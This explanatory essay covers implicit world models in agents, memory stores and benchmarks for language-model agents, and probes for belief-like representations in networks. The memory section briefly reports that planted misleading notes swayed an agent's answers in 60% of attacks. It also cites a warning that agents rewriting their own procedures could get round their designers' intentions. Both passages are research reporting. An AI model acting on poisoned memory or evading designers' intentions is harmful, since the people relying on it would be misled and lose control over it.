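To see why, imagine that the robot has to get through a door on its next move and can push either the left door or the right one. If it pushes the left door, we learn that this door opens at least as often as the right one. But both doors might open equally often, in which case either choice is perfect, so the left door's probability of opening could be anything from 0 to 1.

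Pursuing new goals also takes less knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Suppose a warning light and an alarm usually come on in the same step. A robot that knows how likely each combination is can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. But if an electrician disconnects the light, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the alarm will still sound.

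Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, using ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least training, tested on the shortest goals, and 0.031 for those with the most training, tested on long goals. Most of this improvement came from the training, which alone reduced the error to 0.066, while longer goals alone reduced it to 0.155.

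All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, which is encouraging, but these agents had learned explicit models and used them to choose their actions. So the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires an implicit one.

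### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between beeping and flashing can succeed half the time whatever *P* is. Even the best policy can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tossing robot always does at least half as well as the best one, but nothing about the door can be learned from its choices.

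The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot wanders around the building at random with its sensors switched off. Eventually it will have pushed the door ten times, and the door will have opened some number of those times, whether or not the robot noticed. The only decision that requires knowledge is whether to beep or flash at the start, and the robot still needs *P* to make it.

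Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals being about what really happens, which lets an agent achieve one without knowing it has done so. If the goals were about the agent's observations instead, an agent whose observations were all identical could be perfect without knowing *P*. A reward for finishing quickly might also undermine the result, because random wandering is slow. Most real robots have to finish in reasonable time and judge their success by their sensors, so the extension doesn't establish how much they need to know.

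Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original procedure lists every order in which the door could open and stick, but only two sequences are needed. If *P* is 0.2, a perfect robot would rather bet on the door sticking seven times in a row (probability 0.21) than on it opening at the first push (0.20), but would choose the first push over the door sticking eight times in a row (0.17). These two choices imply that *P* is between 0.188 and 0.203.

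### How much a single goal reveals

All these results require an agent that can do many tasks. Harwood and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at only one, collecting as much of a single reward as possible. The reward depends on the state and can't be the same in every state. The agent sees the state, has no memory and doesn't choose at random, so its policy is a list with one action for each state.

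Suppose we know nothing about the environment and treat all possible transition rules as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning the agent's optimal policy then gives us exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits.

The proof works by counting. There are 4¹⁰ possible policies, about a million. If we swap the effects of two actions in one state of an environment, the new best policy is the old one with those two actions swapped in that state. So each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the result. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in 4¹⁰, which is 20 bits of information about the environment.

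These 20 bits are very little compared with a full model. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 independent transition probabilities, each of which could take any value between 0 and 1. Writing down the policy also takes exactly 20 bits, so the agent needs to know only the list of actions. The result means that every entry in that list depends on how the environment works.

The formula also holds for an agent that cares only about the reward at the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This is consistent with the finding that agents seeking immediate results reveal nothing about any transition probability, because the two results measure different things. When the robot pushes the left door, we learn that the left door is at least as good as the right one. This rules out half of the possible environments, which is one bit of information, but it doesn't limit how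 often either door opens.

### A model in the policy or in the agent

The theorems show what someone could work out from a policy, but not that the agent consults an inner model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about what form an internal model must take.

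The procedure can recover accurate transition probabilities even from a lookup table, which never predicts anything. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A table that covers the either-or questions about all of them, with 25 pushes each, needs about 52,000 entries for the opening signals, plus 400 entries with directions for getting from any state to any other. If someone fills it in correctly, the recovered probabilities will be accurate, but the table is useless for any goal that isn't listed.

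Richens and colleagues argue that a network's policy depends on its internal activity, so that activity must contain information about the environment. This is true, but the information may not be in a usable form. A railway timetable contains information about hills, because trains take longer to climb them, but few people would call it a map of the hills.

A better argument for an inner model is that the table is feasible only because the proof uses so few goals. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no table could list all the deep ones. A system that handled them all would have to compute its answers, and a model of the environment would be an obvious way to do that. This is a plausible guess about how real systems work, but the theorems don't prove it.

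The theorems also concern how the environment actually works, not how the agent believes it works. The pizza drone with the wrong map has a model, but the drone fails too often to meet the theorems' conditions. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can also recover a mistaken model if we assume that the agent's choices would be good in a world that matched that model. This assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be evidence that it has one.

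So Brooks could accept all the theorems. They don't require anyone to build explicit representations into a robot, and a can-collecting robot has a far narrower range of goals than they assume. But they conflict with the hope that a very general agent could avoid learning how its environment works.

### Taxi routes and orbits

A system can predict very well in ordinary conditions without having a coherent model of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks learned to give directions in which nearly every turn was legal. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these directions included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

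What a taxi can do next depends only on where it is, but the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same junction. They also coped badly with detours. When the researchers occasionally forced a network to take a different turn from the one it had chosen, the share of valid routes could fall from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random routes instead of efficient ones coped much better, probably because it had seen more of the ways a journey can go wrong.

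This fits the theorems well. They imply that a system without an accurate model must do badly on some long goals or after some changes, even if it does well on ordinary journeys, so testing it only on those journeys will miss the problem.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas, which suggests that the network had not learned one general law. The test is indirect, however, because a network might use Newton's law in a form that the extra training fails to bring out.

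In one sense this network has a world model, since it predicts what happens next, although it doesn't have to account for actions. Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. The difference matters when something changes. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, we could calculate what would happen to the planets from Newton's law, but not from a record of their usual orbits.

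## What does memory add, and where does a language-model agent keep it?

A world model describes how an environment works, but not what has happened in it so far. For that an agent needs memory, which is information kept from earlier steps that can change later actions. An outside observer can test for memory by checking whether two histories that end in the same observation can lead the agent to different actions, or to different action probabilities. If they never do, the agent has no memory in this sense, even if it stores extensive logs.

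Suppose the parcel robot has taken two readings. The latest indicates room A, and the earlier one indicated either A or B. A robot with memory can enter room A if the readings agree and take another reading if they conflict, whereas a robot without memory has to do the same thing in both cases.

### The memoryless robot

The best a memoryless robot can do is take one reading and enter the room it names. It finds the parcel 80% of the time, so its expected score is

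0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 1 = 3.

More readings wouldn't help, because each would replace the one before it. The robot would lose another point and still be at 80%. A robot that keeps a running count can wait until one room is two readings ahead of the other, which raises its expected score to 5.29. Both robots have the same scanner and world model, so the whole gain comes from memory.

Memory adds nothing when the latest observation already contains everything that matters. With a scanner that was always right, both robots would score 9.

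### Summaries and finite-state controllers

The counting robot only needs to remember which room is ahead and by how much. The million or so possible sequences of twenty readings reduce to 21 possible leads. The lead is enough because any two sequences with the same lead give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, notes that the belief state is always such a summary. An agent with a correct model can therefore keep its probabilities and discard the history.

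The summary an agent needs to keep depends on its world model. If the robot knows that its scanner is right 80% of the time, a count of 12 to 10 is as strong evidence as a count of 2 to 0. If it doesn't know how accurate the scanner is, 12 to 10 is much weaker evidence, because a scanner whose readings conflict so often is probably not much use. That robot would have to remember both counts rather than just the difference between them.

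An agent can also work with less than a belief state. A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines an action, and each observation moves the controller to another state or leaves it in the same one. The counting robot needs only five states. In three of them (rooms level, A ahead by one, B ahead by one), it takes a reading. In the other two (A ahead by two, B ahead by two), it enters the room that is ahead. This controller uses no probabilities but still scores 5.29.

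*Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (1999) treats the memoryless agent as a special case that has one internal state per observation, where each observation always leads to the same state. At the other extreme, an agent that responded differently to every possible history would need infinitely many states in a task that never ends.

Some problems have no optimal finite controller, although Hansen proves that a finite controller can get as close to the optimum as one likes. Hansen tried this on nine small problems with about nine environment states on average. Some had small, optimal controllers. For others, the program built up several hundred internal states and still hadn't reached the optimum, so even a small environment can require a lot of memory.

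### Four places to keep information

A language model by itself is like the memoryless robot, except that its latest observation can be as long as a book. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as *stateless*, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next. A chat assistant seems to remember the start of a conversation because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every turn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists "state management" among the jobs of the scaffold, which it calls the harness.

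| Store | Who writes it | How long it lasts | How the model gets at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The training process | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Every calculation uses them |
| Text in the context window | The user, the scaffold, the tools and the model | Until the scaffold drops or shortens it | The model processes all of it at each call |
| Cached computation | The software that runs the model | Usually seconds to hours | Automatically, when a prompt begins with the same text as before |
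| External notes and databases | The model, the scaffold or a person | Until someone deletes them | A search or a file request, whose result goes into the context window |

The weights contain a great deal of information, but they usually fail the functional test for memory because they stay the same while the agent works, so they can't make it act differently after different histories. Training the model on the agent's own experience changes this. Sumers and colleagues mention XTX, an agent that periodically retrained a small language model on its own highest-scoring runs.

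Cached computation, the intermediate results that software saves to avoid processing the same text twice, doesn't pass the test either. If someone deletes the cache, the model recomputes the results from the text. This takes longer and costs more, but the agent's behaviour stays essentially the same.

That leaves the context window and external notes. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared them by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna several memory systems. The simplest put as much of the recent history as would fit straight into the context window. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, it got 94% of answers right, more than any external system. But on conversations of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it got only 30% right, while the external systems got between 45% and 60%.

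The context-window approach also used more tokens, around 100,000 or more for every question about earlier conversations, compared with 1,200 to 12,000 for the external systems. But the external systems needed time to store information. On one benchmark, the slowest took about 25 minutes per question, nearly all of it on storage, while the context-window approach took less than three seconds.

### Working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory

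Sumers and colleagues also classify memories by what they contain, using categories from psychology. Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot.

- *Working memory* holds what the robot needs for its current decision, such as its goal and the present lead.
- *Episodic memory* holds past experiences: on Tuesday the scanner named A twice, but the parcel was in B.
- *Semantic memory* holds general facts about the world and the robot itself, such as that the scanner is unreliable near the lift.
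- *Procedural memory* holds ways of doing things. Sumers and colleagues include both the agent's code and the model's weights.

The weights don't fit neatly into one category, since they also encode many facts. But the categories help explain how an agent learns. The robot can review several failed trips in its episodic memory, conclude that the lift interferes with the scanner, and save that as a semantic memory. Sumers and colleagues count any writing to long-term memory as learning. They warn that letting an agent rewrite its procedures is much riskier than letting it rewrite its facts or experiences, because the agent could introduce bugs or get round its designers' intentions.

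*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes this framework for distinguishing facts from experiences without giving them different rules for updating. An agent should keep a fact until better evidence replaces it, but it can let most experiences fade once it has learned from them. An agent that applied one rule to both might forget where the lift is because nobody had asked about it lately, or keep a record of every trip it ever made.

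### Writing, retrieving and revising

Most external memories work in a cycle:

1. *Write.* After each exchange, the scaffold saves what was said, or the model calls a tool to save a note. Some systems keep the original wording, while others reduce it to short facts.
2. *Retrieve.* When a new message arrives, the system searches for related notes and copies the best matches into the context window. It usually compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
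3. *Revise.* The system compares new notes with old ones and decides whether to keep both, merge them, or replace or retire the old one.

Revision is difficult because similarity search doesn't account for whether a note is up to date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If an agent has a note about each team, both match the question "which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. In a test on 468 real facts that had changed, a standard similarity search put an outdated note first 53% of the time.

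Sorting the two best matches by date put a current note first 93% of the time, but the old note was still in the context window, where it could mislead the model. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top result for every question. The only difference was that one also returned outdated notes further down. When the notes showed no dates, the outdated ones reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for another.

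Overwriting the old note avoids this problem, but the system has to recognise that two notes are about the same fact. Matching people and organisations by their full names put a current note first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Overwriting also makes mistakes permanent, so some systems keep the old note and mark it as out of date.

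### What the benchmarks find

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether systems notice that something they stored has stopped being true. Each of their 400 scenarios contains an early remark and a later one that undermines it without mentioning it. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. Unrelated conversations surround both remarks. The system then has to answer three kinds of question:

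- whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day";
- a request for a commuting plan, with no mention of bicycles or legs.

In May 2026 the best existing model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of all questions correctly with the conversations in its context window. It did far better on direct questions about the change. When both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lived, it got 92% of the direct questions right, but only 30% of those that assumed the old state. When it had to reason from one thing to another, as from the leg to the bicycle, it correctly answered only 14% of the questions that assumed the old state.

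Scores have risen since then. In November, Goel and colleagues reported 70% for GPT-5.6 Luna with the history in its context window, and between 36% and 57% with external memory systems. *TRACE* (2026) reports about 90% for its own method on two of its three groups of harder scenarios. These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to better memory.

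Systems now score close to the maximum on *LongMemEval*, an older test of memory for conversations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6%. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conversations with up to 115 million tokens of records of agents using websites. Its 451 questions are about what a new colleague would have to learn, such as where a button is, what clicking it does, and which errors keep coming back. A small model answered about 1% correctly without the records and 48.5% with an ordinary search through them. The best system, which saved the records as files and had a coding agent look through them, scored 72.5% and took about two minutes per question.

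When a memory system answers wrongly, it has often found the right note but not used it properly. On the questions that assumed the old state, Chao and colleagues found that the search in one system, LightMem, returned the newer remark 77.5% of the time, yet LightMem still answered 99% of those questions wrongly. The problem began when LightMem stored the newer remark. It often found the old note at that point, but it classified only 3.3% of the old notes it found as needing an update. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 13 memory set-ups. When a system failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times more often than it was missing.

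Processing the notes can also lead to worse answers. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with a plain search through the original conversations, using GPT-5.6 Luna on the older LongMemEval. One round of plain search scored 82% and two rounds scored 90%. Only two of the memory systems beat one round, and none beat two. Some had lost details when they condensed the conversations, while others had split the evidence across several notes or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question. This explanation fits the results of Goel and colleagues, where the two external systems that kept the original wording did best on the longest conversations. But He and colleagues also found that some memory systems beat plain search on a benchmark that required more than finding a remark.

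Corrections are harder still. When users asked for a fact to be deleted, the best system that Goel and colleagues tested complied 47% of the time. No system succeeded on more than 4% of edits, but the edit test was strict because the agent also had to correct other facts that depended on the changed one.

Most of these tests evaluate answers, whereas the functional definition is about actions. The test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) is closer to that definition because it checks whether a tool-using agent acts on the latest value of a fact.

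### Is a notebook a memory?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a human version of this question in their essay *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, so being outside his head is not enough reason to exclude it from his memory.

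They thought Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what it says. Not every notebook meets these conditions. They also considered requiring that he had previously accepted the information, but weren't sure this was necessary.

Language-model agents meet these conditions to different degrees. Some scaffolds fetch related notes before every turn, much as Otto habitually checks his notebook. Others let the model decide whether to search, and a model that rarely searches has access to its notes but doesn't routinely use them. Agents do tend to trust the notes they retrieve. When Goel and colleagues planted misleading notes in their own memory system, with no screening in place, the notes influenced the agent's answers in 60% of 360 attacks.

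The main objection is that a record isn't a memory unless the system owns it and uses it in the right way. A diary doesn't remember the events it records, and reading about an event is different from remembering it. In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher imagine a man who sees an accident, describes it to a friend, and then loses his memory of it after a blow to the head. The friend repeats the description to him. He now knows what happened because he saw it and described it, but he doesn't remember it. One could say the same of a language model that reads its old notes, since it processes them exactly as it would process a stranger's notes.

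A language model depends more on its notes and context window than Otto does on his notebook. Without them, it has only what it learned in training, whereas Otto without his notebook still recognises his friends and knows roughly what he was doing a minute ago.

Much of this dispute is about where to draw the agent's boundary. Suppose a memoryless parcel robot chalks the current lead on a wall and looks at the wall before every action. It scores 5.29, the same as if it stored the count internally, and *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* treats agents with a finite external memory as another kind of finite-state controller. The chalk mark is the agent's memory if the agent includes the wall. If the agent is only the robot, the mark is part of its latest observation and the agent has no memory. Likewise, a language model has no memory of its earlier calls,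 but a language-model agent that includes the model's notes can remember a lot from them.

The objection about ownership still matters when someone else can write on the wall. Goel and colleagues point out that a user may let many agents share one memory system. If another agent wrote that the parcel is in room A, the robot learns this from the note much as it would from a porter's message. It seems reasonable to count a note as an agent's own memory only if the agent's earlier observations or actions put it there. This test includes Otto's notebook and excludes a note planted by an attacker. The agent can apply it only if its notes record where they came from.

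## When does an internal state count as a belief?

A robot can store the sentence "the parcel is in room A" without believing it. The sentence might be an old note that the robot never consults, or a customer's guess that it recorded. Logicians, probability theorists and philosophers give different accounts of what else a belief requires. In logic, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. In probability theory, a belief is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with the evidence according to Bayes's rule. Many philosophers define a belief by its role, as a state that responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs in inference, and guides action.

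### Every world the agent considers possible

The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed the logical definition of belief in 1962, and Wooldridge and Jennings explain it with a card game. Suppose a poker player holds the ace of spades. She could write every possible deal on a separate sheet of paper, then throw away each sheet that conflicts with what she knows. The remaining sheets are her possible worlds. She has the ace of spades in all of them, so she believes that she has it. Her opponent has the king of hearts in only some of them, so she has no belief either way about that card. The definition describes what she believes, not how she stores it in her head.

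This definition can handle a case that ordinary logic gets wrong. Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, and ordinary logic lets us substitute one name for the other, so it would follow that Janine believes Cronos is the father of Jupiter. But she may think that Jupiter is a different god. If names can refer to different individuals in different worlds, the inference fails, because Zeus and Jupiter are two gods in some world that Janine considers possible. Similarly, a robot may believe that parcel 117 is in room A without believing that the parcel it has to fetch is there, if it doesn't know that they are the same parcel.

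The definition has the same disadvantage as the belief-desire-intention logics: it makes every agent a perfect reasoner. If one statement implies another, the second is true in every possible world where the first is true, so an agent that believes the first must also believe the second, however long the proof. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove. Under this definition, a logician who accepted the axioms from which the theorem follows would have believed it before it was proved.

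Hector Levesque tried to fix this by separating a small set of explicit beliefs from the much larger set of implicit beliefs that follow from them. Kurt Konolige's *deduction model* departs further from possible worlds. In it, an agent has a list of stored sentences and a set of inference rules, and believes only what it can derive from the list using those rules. Suppose a robot has stored "the parcel is in A or B" and "the parcel is not in B". It believes that the parcel is in A only if one of its rules lets it eliminate an option. This model is much more realistic for a program with a database of sentences, but someone has to look inside the program to apply it, and it is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no such list.

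### Degrees of belief

The parcel robot's scanner identifies the correct room 80% of the time, so no reading can rule out either room. Under the logical definition, the robot would never believe the parcel is in room A, even after twenty readings that all indicated A. Probabilities can represent how strongly the evidence favours A.

With the symbols of the POMDP, Bayes's rule turns the old belief *b* into the new belief *b*′ after action *a* and observation *o*:

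*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / P(*o*).

The sum uses the transition rule to predict where the environment is after the action. The agent then multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state made the observation, and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A reading doesn't move the parcel, so in this case the sum is just the old probability. If the robot starts at 0.5 and the reading names A, its new probability for A is

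(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If another reading names A, the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

The calculation is easier with odds. Each reading that indicates A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so two such readings raise them from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1. A reading that indicates B divides the odds by 4, so one reading of each kind returns the robot's probability for A to 0.5.

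The aged scanner is right only 60% of the time, so two agreeing readings justify odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. A robot that still uses an accuracy of 80% will calculate 0.94.

The two definitions still conflict if we say that the robot believes anything to which it gives a probability above, say, 0.9. Suppose it has to find ten parcels and has taken two agreeing readings for each. It gives each parcel's likely room a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94, so it believes it is right about each parcel. By the logical definition, it should also believe that it is right about all ten. But if the parcels are independent, the probability of that is only (16/17)¹⁰, or about 0.55, which is below the threshold.

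Probability theory also idealises the agent, because the standard axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. Levine describes an alternative called *logical induction*, which lets an agent be unsure about a theorem that nobody has proved yet. The agent prices each arithmetical sentence like a share and revises the prices as proofs appear. Its prices are good enough if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk could make unlimited profits from them.

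### Finding beliefs through bets

If a belief is a state with a certain role, the robot's 0.94 qualifies because readings change it and it determines which room the robot enters. An engineer could test the second condition by changing the stored number to 0.06 and seeing whether the robot enters room B. If the robot still entered room A, the number would be only a record and would not be guiding its actions.

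Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two methods. One is to offer someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. If she chooses the bet on P, she presumably thinks P is more likely. The other is to ask her for the probability *x* that a statement is true, then pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone who thinks the statement is 80% likely expects 84 cents if she says 0.8, but only 80 cents if she claims to be certain, so she expects more money if she answers honestly.

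These methods don't carry over to language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that such models had little behaviour to study, because they didn't plan far ahead or act on the world. That argument is out of date for language-model agents, which act over many steps. But neural networks are easier to study than people in one way, because researchers can read and change every number inside a network, as the engineer did with the robot.

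### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The network received only lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, with no rules and no information about the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this accuracy, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all the training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

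They then tested whether the network's internal activity encoded the board, using a *probe*, a separate small program that learns to predict some property from that activity. Their probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so most of the information about the board came from training.

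A simpler, linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, was wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time. A linear probe can't recover the colours from this representation, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. The earlier probe failed because it was trained to detect colour, even though the network had a simple representation of the board.

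To test whether the network used this representation, Nanda and colleagues edited it. For example, they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that could never arise in legal play.

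This is good evidence that the network has something like a belief about the board. After an edit, it predicts moves that would be legal if the edited board were the real one, much as a person with an out-of-date map plans a route along roads that no longer exist. Editing information that was present in the activity but played no role in choosing moves wouldn't have this effect.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network, in which it first updates an internal representation of the board and then uses that to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this account incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it must have had some other way of finding them. It might have relied on the fact that most empty squares are legal moves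 when few are left. But editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so the network was still using it.

### Uncertainty about a hidden process

The list of moves completely determines an Othello board, so the network didn't need degrees of belief about it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested for such degrees of belief by training small networks on symbols generated by processes with hidden states.

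One of their examples shows how a belief differs from a prediction. A process repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If she sees 0 and then 1, she can be sure that the next digit is random and that the one after it is 0. If she sees 1 and then 0, either digit could have been the random one, and the digit after next is 1 with probability 3/4. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that stored only its prediction for that digit could not distinguish the two cases and would predict the digit after it less accurately.

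In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and output three symbols. For each sequence of symbols, Shai and colleagues used Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each state. They plotted the results in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the points formed an intricate fractal. They then looked for a linear formula to convert the 64 numbers in the network's final layer into the three probabilities. The formula's output closely reproduced the fractal.

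A flexible enough formula might produce a pattern from anything, so they ran several checks. When they paired the activity with the probabilities for the wrong sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A formula fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%.

Shai and colleagues also used a process in which many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. If the network stored only this prediction, it should represent these beliefs identically. But the distances between its representations matched the distances between the Bayesian beliefs very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between the next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

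The experiment didn't test whether editing the beliefs changes the predictions, so it shows that the network computes something very close to Bayesian probabilities, but not that it uses them. The paper also mentions a hand-built network that handles this second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Failing to find a linear representation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no beliefs.

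In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 networks on a three-state process for ten times as long. The networks' predictions and their representations of the Bayesian beliefs improved together, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. In one network, trained for ten times longer still, the representations stopped getting closer to the Bayesian beliefs, moved slightly away and then levelled off. A network of limited size can't represent these probabilities exactly, so it may have been settling on an approximation.

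In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a stream of symbols that combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Representing every combination of these states takes 242 dimensions, but keeping a separate belief about each process takes only 10 in total. The networks learned the separate beliefs and used about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242. They also started with separate beliefs when the processes weren't independent, although this made their predictions worse. A robot that did the same with two parcels would have a probability for each one's location, but couldn't represent that the parcels always travel together.

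### From toy processes to language models

These networks were tiny and trained only on the hidden processes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.2, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities it gave for the next number closely matched the curve, and its internal activity reflected the curve's average and spread.

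When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new average. They also became much more spread out, as one would expect of a reasoner no longer sure what was going on, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Sarfati and colleagues could also shift the predictions by editing the model's internal activity. Moving the activity in a straight line towards the pattern for a different average made the predictions too spread out, but moving it along the curve where the model's own representations lay kept the spread about right. So the model uses this representation, at least for lists of numbers.

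Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while software pushed its activity in one of eight hidden directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and after each token there was a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller model on the documents. A probe of the new model's activity identified the current direction 58% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process 76% of the time.

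The probe matched the ideal observer's probabilities moderately well (R² = 0.49). A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from detecting each direction's effect on the text. Only the remaining 0.08 seems to reflect information about which direction is likely to come next. This advantage disappeared before the first switch in each document, where such information is useless.

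### Four conditions

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden state and could calculate what the network should believe. Nobody can do this for everything a language model might believe about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy.* The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
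- *Coherence.* It obeys the laws of logic or probability, at least roughly, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model relies on it to decide what to output.

A system can meet the accuracy requirement and still have some false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the requirement to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before we can work out what she thinks about anything else. The pizza drone with one wrong label on its map can meet the requirement because most of the map is right.

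Researchers usually look for such a representation with a *truth probe*. They collect sentences they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activity in one layer. They then train the probe to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones using only this activity. If the probe also works on new sentences, it may be detecting how the model represents truth.

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than the model's beliefs. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.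 A probe that detected whether the model believes penguins can fly should have handled the negated sentence too.

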